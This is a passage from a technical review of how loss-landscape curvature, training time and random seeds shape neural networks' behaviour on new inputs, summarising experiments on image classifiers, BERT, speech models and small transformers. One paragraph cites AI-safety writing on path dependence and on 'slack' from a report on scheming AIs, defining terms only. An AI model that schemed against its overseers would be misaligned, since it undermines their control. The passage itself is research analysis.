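Other researchers have since used the method in physics. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a network that identifies phases of matter. The paper explains that the gradients of typical examples tend to lie along stiff directions, while those of unusual examples may lie along near-flat ones. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neural network with an adjustable quantum circuit.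 On an iris flower classification task, the score had a correlation of 0.86 with the spread of 20 trained circuits.

Madras and colleagues did not vary the training time. Their results support the role of sensitivity in the formula but do not test the factor exp(−hτ).

### When flat directions leave predictions alone

Moving a network's weights a long way along flat directions can have almost no effect. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. Moving the weights by half the length of the weight vector along the 500 flattest directions changed none of the labels the network assigned to the points. Moving them about a hundredth as far along the three stiffest directions noticeably changed the boundary between the categories.

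They found the same pattern in a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 62,000 parameters. Even after they moved its parameters far along low-curvature directions, it gave the same label as before to more than 99 percent of both the training and the held-out images.

Maddox and colleagues conclude that flat directions contain no additional information about the learned function. The formula for leftover error predicts this for inputs like the training data, since the mean squared sensitivity on such inputs is close to h. But their CIFAR-10 test did not include corrupted or otherwise shifted images, and their theorem covers only predictions on the training inputs.

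The movements were also random combinations of many directions. A movement of length 10 spread evenly over 60,000 directions has a component of only about 0.04 along each, so it would barely change the output on an input where the output is highly sensitive to just one of them.

Models of cells provide stronger contrary evidence, because some of their successful predictions were for new conditions. The 48-parameter growth-factor model correctly predicted the results of experiments that disturbed the cell in ways absent from the original data. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) reports that some of the model's parameters were uncertain by as much as a factor of a million.

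Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, give a formula that helps explain this. In the linear approximation, the variance of a prediction at x is

Σᵢ gᵢ(x)²/hᵢ.

In this formula, hᵢ is the sum of the squared sensitivities over all the data points, in units of the measurement error. The growth-factor model had 68 data points, so a prediction that resembles them has a squared sensitivity of about hᵢ/68. Each direction adds about 1/68 to the variance, however flat it is. All 48 directions together add about 0.7, so the prediction is roughly as precise as a single measurement.

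The successful predictions must have depended mostly on parameter combinations that the original data had already determined. If a new experiment had a squared sensitivity of 1 to a direction with h = 0.000001, that direction alone would have added a million to the variance of its prediction. A near-flat direction therefore matters for a new experimental condition or kind of input only if the sensitivity to that direction is high compared with that of the original data.

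The linear approximation can be poor in sloppy directions. Gutenkunst and colleagues used it to estimate the uncertainty in the activity of a protein called Mek after a dose of nerve growth factor. Compared with a random sample of parameter sets that fit the data, the formula greatly overestimated the uncertainty, especially in the first few minutes. The quadratic rise in the loss is so small in these directions that higher-order terms limit how far the parameters can move. In other cases the formula can underestimate the uncertainty. It may also be inaccurate for the leftover error of a neural network, whose output may be far from linear over a long distance in parameter space.

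### When sloppy models stop predicting

The growth-factor model failed when White and colleagues tested it on experiments that depend on its sloppy directions. Another group had used a computer to choose, from more than 160,000 candidates, five experiments that together were supposed to determine every parameter to within 10 percent.

White and colleagues simulated these experiments with a more realistic 70-parameter model that describes each enzyme reaction in two steps. They chose its parameters so that the simpler description would be off by no more than 10 percent for any single reaction. Then they fitted the original 48-parameter model to the simulated results.

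With 7,000 data points, the total squared error should have been about 7,000 in units of the measurement variance, but it was never below 96,000. The fit still narrowed the parameters to within about 40 percent, but the model lost its predictive power. The range within one standard deviation of a prediction covered almost every possible result.

The cause was the missing reaction steps, not loosely constrained parameters. The model could leave out those steps because the original experiments were insensitive to them, but the new experiments were sensitive to them.

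A model of DNA repair failed in a similar way on real data. It has six parameters and predicts how many cells in a mouse's intestine survive two doses of radiation. After fitting 19 experiments, it correctly predicted that survival depends on whether the larger dose comes first. White and colleagues then added experiments chosen to determine the parameters more precisely. The model's estimated systematic error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement error, and it no longer predicted the effect of dose order.

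Poor predictions on new inputs are not enough to show that a direction is unsettled, because the model may lack something those inputs require, and longer training would not add it.

### Equally accurate networks that disagree

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out inputs. To see how differently such models behave on new inputs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seeds. The researchers then tested them on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

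| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Pixelation increased the spread in accuracy across the networks more than twentyfold. If each network made its errors independently at random on the 50,000 images, the standard deviation would be only about 0.2 points, so the differences between the networks are real. Accuracy on held-out images did not predict which networks would do well on pixelated ones.

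The spread was much smaller for brightness and ObjectNet, even though accuracy on ObjectNet was low. A drop in average accuracy therefore doesn't always come with large differences in accuracy between networks. But networks with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual images. A typical pair of networks gave different answers for 51 percent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25 percent of the held-out ImageNet images from the same categories.

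More training data did not remove the differences. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier, fine-tuned from a single network already trained on 300 million images. The copies' accuracy varied by 0.1 points on held-out images, 0.8 points on pixelated images and 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

These results show that training leaves some behavior on new inputs undetermined, but they do not show that near-flat directions are the cause. D'Amour and colleagues did not measure the curvature of these networks or how much their outputs change along near-flat directions. Networks trained with different seeds can also end up far apart, differing in stiff directions as well as near-flat ones.

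A more direct test would be to move one network only along its unsettled directions, by about the distance left to cover when training stops. If near-flat directions cause most of the spread, the network's accuracy on pixelated images should vary by about 2.4 points while its accuracy on held-out images stays almost the same.

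## How much of the outcome is fixed early in training?

Early training usually determines which low-loss region a network ends up in, but it doesn't determine where in that region the network stops. Individual predictions also keep changing long afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from splitting or disturbing a run partway through, or from training many networks that differ only in their random seeds.

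### Splitting one run into two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) partly trained an image classifier and made two copies. They finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' final weights. If the error never rose more than 2 percentage points above the two copies' average error, they counted the copies as linearly connected, meaning that both lie in one low-error region.

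When they split the run at the very start, only the smallest network, a digit classifier, produced connected copies. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits did produce connected copies:

| Network | Images | Earliest split with connected copies | Error at the split | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training | about 20% | 6.3% |
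| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

These figures are for held-out images. On the training images, ResNet-50 reached this point later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any split tested.

Copies split off late in training have fewer steps left to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the split and trained every copy for the full number of steps. The results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 did not change.

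Linearly connected copies can still be far apart. Two ResNet-20 copies from the 3 percent split ended up separated by more than half the distance a network travels in a full run. A quadratic loss shows how this can happen. If two copies are a distance D apart along a direction with curvature h, the loss halfway between them is hD²/8 below the average of the two ends, so there is no barrier at any distance. With h = 0.000001 and D = 10, the dip is only about 0.00001. Linear connectivity therefore can't show whether two copies agree along near-flat directions.

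Frankle and colleagues also counted the images that the two copies classified differently. For ordinary networks, this number barely depended on when they made the split, so sharing a region did not make the copies' predictions more alike. It did for pruned networks, from which they had removed most of the weights. For a pruned ResNet-20, the number of disagreements fell from about 1,100 of 10,000 held-out images to about 350 once the copies shared a region.

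### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from this design by showing both copies the same images in the same order, so that the copies differed only by one small disturbance to the weights at a chosen moment. For a ResNet-20 at the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to leave a loss barrier between the final networks. The same disturbances made after 0.5 percent of training left much lower barriers. Halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth the size of the initial weights left any barrier.

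Near-flat directions cannot explain this sensitivity by themselves. On a quadratic loss, a disturbance along a direction with positive curvature h shrinks as exp(−hτ), so in a near-flat direction it persists but never grows. Constant negative curvature would make it grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth but found none in either the distance between the copies or the barrier. The mechanism behind the sensitivity is still unknown.

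Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the copies also don't seem to be the same network with its units in a different order. A wider, shallower network with a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) was more stable, but a disturbance at the start of training still left a barrier.

Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished network on a new task, is usually more stable, but more pretraining doesn't always make it more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They found a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer language model, on math problems.

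### Regularization early and late

Another way to look for early commitment is to change the training rules partway through. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and switched weight decay on or off at various points. A ResNet-18 trained with weight decay throughout had an error of about 5 percent on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Stopping the decay after 100 epochs made no noticeable difference. Starting it only at epoch 50 raised the error to about 7 percent, even though the network then trained for 150 epochs on the same loss function as the network that had decay throughout.

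They also applied weight decay for a single window of 50 epochs. A window at the start gave almost the full benefit, and later windows gave much less. By contrast, a 50-epoch window of random crops and reflections of the images helped about equally at any stage.

Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay works by steering the early part of training, not by changing where the loss is lowest. When weight decay started late, the weights still moved, so the network was not stuck, but they didn't reach a better solution.

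Some of this effect could come from the learning rate, which fell by 3 percent per epoch. The first 50 epochs therefore contain about 78 percent of the training time τ, and the first 100 contain about 95 percent. Weight decay that starts at epoch 50 acts for 150 of the 200 epochs but only about 22 percent of τ. A second schedule, which kept the rate constant for long stretches, gave similar results, so the concentration of τ in the early epochs can't be the whole explanation unless it also occurred under that schedule. A fully constant rate would have been the cleanest comparison, but the network did not converge with it.

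Arefin and colleagues found similar evidence in language models, where applying weight decay only during the first 44 percent of training improved the final loss. Both studies measured performance only on held-out inputs.

### Language models with different seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed sets the starting weights and how the text is shuffled into batches. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

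Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, rose to about 0.7 between models trained with different seeds around step 1,000. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a four-choice question with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

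van der Wal and colleagues also compared each model with its own final version. At step 10,000, or 7 percent of the way through, this kappa was only about 0.5 too. Many of the final answers were therefore still open at a stage when the image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had already committed to a region.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks the full next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds. Between steps 16 and 256, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context. Their loss kept falling during this period, so each model was still getting closer to the true distribution. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while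 the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

The models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as pronouns. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than before training. This would be expected if differences between the models persist along near-flat directions. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so directions that affect only those tokens have low curvature and settle slowly. But Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure curvature, and small models might also disagree on rare tokens because they lack the capacity to learn them.

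### Same starting weights, different behavior on new inputs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

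On held-out MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the runs on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, while random guessing would give 50 percent.

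The spread in accuracy between runs depended heavily on the kind of new input. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. On the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent.

Finite test sets can make identical training procedures look more variable than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this sampling noise from real differences between runs, using 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited data of the same kind was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. McCoy and colleagues also used BERT-base, but sampling noise can't explain the range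 of 0 to 66 percent that they found.

These differences could come from positions along a near-flat direction, or the runs could have ended in separate regions. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took the five best and five worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap pairs and measured the loss on straight lines between them. They found no loss barriers within the good group or within the bad group, but there were barriers between good and bad models, even on ordinary held-out MNLI pairs. Across the models, the region a model ended in predicted its performance on HANS better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

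Much of the spread therefore comes from separate regions, although a curved low-loss path could still connect the two groups, as such paths often join trained networks when straight ones don't. Position within a region also mattered. On the line between two bad models, the HANS loss fell considerably while the ordinary loss stayed low, but accuracy on HANS did not always improve.

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned a second set of models to recognize duplicate questions and tracked them during training. Some models that began near the boundary between the two groups drifted into the better one later in training. Models near the center of either group became more firmly part of it. Early training therefore fixed the strategy of only some runs.

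Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy found the same contrast in speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026). They fine-tuned about 53 million parameters of the speech model Granite-Speech-2B on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, in six runs that started from identical weights. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out, clearly read audiobooks. They differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, where the run that did best on the audiobooks did worst. Three runs of a larger version, with an 8-billion-parameter decoder, differed by up to 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

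These differences can't come from the starting weights, because the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues removed dropout, 78 percent of the variation in their main fairness measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, remained. The order of the data is the most likely cause of this remaining variation, though they did not control for small rounding differences between runs on the graphics processors.

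Training longer did not make the runs more alike. With three passes through the data instead of one, the variation between seeds grew by a factor of 1.20 for the ethnicity gap and 1.68 for a similar measure across accents. Along a direction that has not yet settled, minibatch noise pushes two plain SGD runs apart in proportion to √τ, so tripling the training time would increase their separation by a factor of about 1.7. The result is compatible with this explanation but supports it only weakly, because the experiment used four seeds and an optimizer other than plain SGD. The runs could also have ended in separate regions. Doubling the amount of speech and making it more varied reduced the differences on most measures but did not eliminate them.

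### One path for many networks

The best contrary evidence comes from Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying in architecture, size, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 snapshots.

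A snapshot's predicted probabilities for all 50,000 training images form one point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of points and looked for a map with few dimensions that preserves those distances. A score of 100 percent would mean a perfect map:

| Images | First 3 dimensions | First 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 76% | 98% |
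| CIFAR-10, held-out | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training | 84% | 96% |

For the CIFAR-10 training images, two dimensions capture about 71 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions during training. The networks follow much the same path from equal probabilities for every category to the correct labels. Architecture affects the path most, followed by the optimizer, and the starting weights matter little. A larger network follows nearly the same path as a smaller one of the same type, only faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined this path.

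Training runs follow a common path in their predictions, but not in their weights. Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same configuration from different starting weights and found that no small number of dimensions could describe the paths the weights took.

Mao and colleagues explain how this can happen in a 2025 analysis of linear models. They study linear regression with random starting weights of variance σ_w² and inputs whose curvatures are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They record the prediction errors on the training inputs at every step from many different starting points, and ask which directions account for the variation.

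The variation has two main parts. The first comes from the targets, meaning the correct outputs. All runs begin near zero and have to reach the same targets, so they share this movement, and it dominates the first few dimensions. The second comes from the starting weights and dominates the tail of smaller dimensions. Summed over all T steps, its size along a direction with curvature h is approximately

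(σ_w²/2η)(1 − exp(−2hτ)),

where η is the learning rate and τ = ηT. For a settled direction, this has leveled off at σ_w²/2η. For an unsettled one, it is about σ_w²hT, so a run ten times as long makes it ten times as large. Longer runs therefore enlarge the tail.

The sum covers the whole path, so it keeps growing until the direction settles, even though the variation between starts shrinks as training erases the starting values.

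The size of the starting weights also matters. If the true weights are at least about nine times as large as the starting ones, fewer than three dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation in the training paths, for every training time and spacing of curvatures tested. With larger starting weights, the paths spread over many more dimensions. Ordinary networks start by assigning nearly equal probabilities to all categories, which corresponds to the low-dimensional case.

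### What the shared path can miss

These measurements could hardly detect the differences that McCoy and colleagues found. Networks that differ along an unsettled direction give nearly the same predictions on the training inputs, even if they disagree on a new input that is sensitive to that direction.

The distance between two networks is also an average over images, so rare disagreements barely change it. Suppose two networks give the same predictions on 9,999 images and opposite answers on one, each with 99 percent confidence. The networks are 0.00016 apart by the measure of Mao and colleagues. By comparison, the distance from equal probabilities to the correct labels is 1.15. If the networks disagree only on a kind of image that the test set lacks, the measured distance is zero.

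Mao and colleagues also built nearly the same map from only 50 of the training images. This is good evidence that the path reflects general progress on the task, but it also means the path can't depend much on behavior that appears only on rare inputs. They tested the networks on training images and ordinary held-out images, not on corrupted or otherwise shifted ones. A direct test would repeat the analysis on the pixelated photographs that D'Amour and colleagues used and check whether the paths from different seeds still coincide.

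### Path dependence and slack

AI safety researchers ask a related question about the goals a model acquires. In a 2022 essay, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger call training highly path-dependent if small changes to it can greatly alter how the final model generalizes. In that case, early interventions could have a large effect on a model's alignment, and predicting the result would require knowing the order in which the model learns things. If path dependence is low, early interventions have little effect because the final result is much the same whatever happens early on. By this definition, the BERT and speech experiments are evidence of high path dependence in fine-tuning, although they measured answers and transcriptions rather than goals.

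Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* uses "slack" for how far training allows models to fall short of the maximum reward. When there is little slack, the fact that a kind of model would get even slightly less reward is a strong reason to expect that training will not produce it. More slack weakens that reason and makes the outcome harder to predict.

Path dependence can occur without slack. On the level valley floor of ½(ab − 1)², every stopping point has zero loss, so there is no slack, but the starting point alone determines where the run ends. Adding the small term 0.005(a − b)² gives a short run some slack, because it can stop at a point with slightly more loss than necessary. If the weights stay positive, a long enough run removes both the slack and the dependence on the starting point.

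## Does stopping earlier or later change behavior on new inputs?

Stopping earlier or later does change behavior on new inputs for several kinds of network. Two checkpoints from one training run can have almost the same training loss and held-out accuracy but behave very differently on new inputs. The later checkpoint sometimes does better and sometimes worse, and in some runs the behavior swings back and forth. It is much less clear that these changes come from movement along near-flat directions, because a network can also move from one low-loss region to another, which changes its position in stiff directions too.

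### Grammar that arrives late

Small transformers that learn English grammar can improve very late in training. To turn "The cat that can't swim can climb" into a question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Can the cat that can't swim climb?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can't the cat that swim can climb?" For a sentence like "The cat can chase the dog that can't swim", both rules give the same question. A training set made only of such sentences doesn't determine which rule a network will use on sentences where the rules differ.

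In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 examples of this task. A second task was to put a verb into the present tense and make it agree with its subject instead of the nearest noun. A third was to close nested brackets of 20 types in arrangements that were not in the training set. Training lasted 300,000 steps for the two grammar tasks and 400,000 for the bracket task.

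Accuracy on new structures kept rising long after held-out accuracy had leveled off. Earlier researchers had stopped training at that point, when average accuracy on new structures was below 40 percent for questions and below 50 percent for tenses. Longer runs raised it to nearly 90 percent for questions and nearly 80 percent for tenses.

Longer training did not help at every depth. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds each of networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and counted the seeds that passed 80 percent accuracy on new structures at any point. On both grammar tasks, most seeds of intermediate depth succeeded, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention grew at every depth, so neither explains the difference. But a tree-shaped calculation, which combines neighboring phrases step by step, best approximated the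 internal workings of networks at the successful depth.

These results show that stopping time matters. A near-flat direction whose best value is far away would produce the same pattern, because moving along it barely changes the training loss. But accuracy can level off while the loss is still falling, so moderately stiff directions could also have been converging late in training.

The late improvement does not always last. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained networks from 50 random seeds on each of several versions of the grammar data, for 300,000 steps per run. Every network reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out sentences. On new structures, some runs settled at 100 percent and others at 0 percent, having adopted one rule or the other. The rest kept swinging between high and low accuracy, so their final accuracy depended on when training stopped.

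How common these unstable runs were depended on the training data. Qin and colleagues added a second task, in which the network repeated a sentence. Most networks learned the correct rule for questions if the repeated sentences had clauses between the subject and the verb, but none of the 50 seeds did without such sentences. Mixing the two kinds of sentence made more runs unstable. When the repeated sentences had fewer than five distinct structures, networks memorized them. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the correct rule.

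Slow movement along a single direction of a quadratic loss can't explain the swings, because it only approaches the best value, apart from a slow random drift. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the two rules. Near-flat directions could still be involved if a small drift is enough to change which rule the model applies to the new sentences, but the experiments don't test this.

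### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that this ability can appear and then disappear while the training loss keeps falling.

Singh and colleagues' network reads eight labeled drawings of handwritten characters and has to label a ninth. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can copy their label. Each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorize that label instead. To test for copying, they assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each prompt, which makes memorized labels useless. To test for memorization, they removed the matching character from the prompt.

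Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose, then gradually declined as the network relied more on memorized labels. Accuracy on the training sequences was already 100 percent, so only the slowly falling loss showed that training was still progressing.

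One suggestion is that copying is slightly inexact because attention always mixes in a little of the examples that don't match, a problem that memorized labels don't have. Cross-entropy loss can therefore keep a slight slope toward memorization even when every answer is correct, as it did for the predictable names in the river-valley work.

A penalty on the squared size of the weights preserved in-context learning throughout training, although the ability still faded when the penalty was too strong. The penalty worked when applied to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located memorized facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, while depth had no consistent effect.

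A modest penalty can stop the change, which suggests that the slope driving it is small. But a small slope does not imply a small curvature, so this is evidence only for the effect of stopping time. The architecture also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary 12-layer network with one that gains layers during training and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. On a similar task with fixed labels, the growing and looped networks kept more of their in-context accuracy than the ordinary one over the same number of steps.

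### Loss against complexity

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use singular learning theory to explain a similar change. Each of their training sequences contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The hidden vector t stays the same within a sequence and comes from a fixed set of M vectors, which they drew once from a Gaussian distribution. The network predicts each y from the pairs before it.

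The network can either estimate t from the prompt by ridge regression, which works for any t, or memorize the M vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. Memorizing gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but it fails when t is new. Its advantage on the training distribution shrinks as M grows, because a larger set of vectors more closely resembles the Gaussian they came from.

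Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each value of M, always from the same starting weights. They recorded when the loss on new vectors was lowest:

| Vectors in the training set, M | Step with the lowest loss on new vectors | Behavior at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
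| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge regression |

For M between 16 and 128, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned toward memorizing. Stopping a run with M = 128 at step 14,700 would therefore give much better results on new vectors than training to the end.

Their explanation starts with Bayesian inference. Let u be the ridge solution and v the memorizing one, with average losses ℓᵤ and ℓᵥ and learning coefficients λᵤ and λᵥ. A larger learning coefficient means that the volume of parameters nearly as good as the solution shrinks faster as the standard for "nearly as good" gets stricter. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds that the posterior gives to the region around u over the region around v is approximately

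n(ℓᵥ − ℓᵤ) + (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n.

The leading part of each solution's free energy is nℓ + λ log n. The first term favors the solution with lower loss, and the second favors the simpler one. Because n grows faster than log n, the solution with lower loss is always favored once n is large enough.

Suppose memorizing has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a learning coefficient 20 higher. At n = 1,000, the lower loss counts for memorizing by 10 and the added complexity counts against it by 138, so the posterior strongly favors ridge regression. At n = 100,000, these figures are 1,000 and 230, so the posterior favors memorizing. The switch comes at about 20,000 examples, or at about 250,000 if the difference in loss is 0.001.

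Carroll and colleagues then let training steps play the part of n, which gives three predictions:

- For small M, memorizing has both lower loss and lower complexity, so training should go straight to it.
- For intermediate M, memorizing has lower loss but higher complexity, so training should approach ridge regression first and leave it later as M grows.
- For large M, the difference in loss is so small that the switch should come only after training has ended.

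The training runs fit this pattern, but the complexity measurements fit it only partly. The estimated learning coefficient of the finished memorizing networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks at about the value of M where the temporary ridge stage first appeared, but it stopped rising above M = 32. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient during training, it jumped near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate values of M but showed no clear jump for the larger ones.

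The theory also implies that networks should eventually memorize at every finite M, but those with M of 362 or more never moved away from behaving like ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible explanations, but leave the question open. They also say that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference and that the principle connecting the two is still unknown.

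Training time alone could explain the same order of events more simply. As M grows, memorizing has a smaller advantage in loss, so the slope toward it is probably weaker and gradient descent takes longer to follow it. Separating the two explanations would require changing the difference in complexity while keeping the difference in loss fixed, but varying M changes both.

The estimates of λ also give little information about near-flat directions here, because the sampler used to compute them, like training, stops before it has explored those directions. The sampler is a noisy form of gradient descent that samples weights around the trained network, and the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss over those weights. On a quadratic loss, each sampling step of size 0.00005 shrinks the distance along a direction with curvature h by a fraction of ½ × 0.00005 × 30 × h. Over the 4,000 steps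 that Carroll and colleagues used, the sampler's equivalent of hτ is therefore only 3h. A direction with h = 0.01 contributes about 0.024 to the estimate, compared with nearly ½ if the sampler ran long enough.

The trade-off also doesn't explain why the network learns grammar late. Both rules give correct answers on the training sentences, so little or no difference in loss drives the network from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues note that their version of the theory doesn't cover moves toward a simpler solution, because explaining those moves requires the smaller terms that the formula omits.

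### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

More pretraining can improve a language model and still make it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on a standard set of science questions. The 7-billion-parameter version did not show this reversal with up to 3 trillion tokens.

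They also trained smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions.

A two-layer linear network, for example, learns a d × d matrix one component at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a component of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise of variance γ² in the weights then adds 2dγ²σ. Learning the component therefore makes the noisy network worse if σ is less than 2dγ², which is 0.02 when d = 100 and γ = 0.01.

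In this example, the weak components that the network learns last do produce the effect. For a single component, the loss is (ab − σ)², and the sum of its two curvatures rises from zero before learning (a = b = 0) to 4σ afterwards (a = b = √σ). This added curvature makes the network fragile, rather than any direction left unsettled.

The length of training may not be the main cause in large models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how much random noise changed the predictions of five language models during pretraining. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity to noise stayed level while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. When they fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, the loss of earlier abilities jumped at the same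 point in pretraining. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In the small-model experiments of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the curvature by pretraining models with an optimizer that favors flatter regions. It calculates each gradient at a nearby point with slightly higher loss. A 60-million-parameter model trained this way on 192 billion tokens forgot 80 percent less than an ordinary model when both were fine-tuned on computer code to the same loss. It also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, so pretraining loss alone does not determine how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5 percent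 of training also reduced forgetting, although lowering it over the last 20 percent gave the best pretraining loss.

Watts and colleagues approximate forgetting by the rise in the pretraining loss, which in terms of eigenvectors is

½ Σᵢ hᵢdᵢ²,

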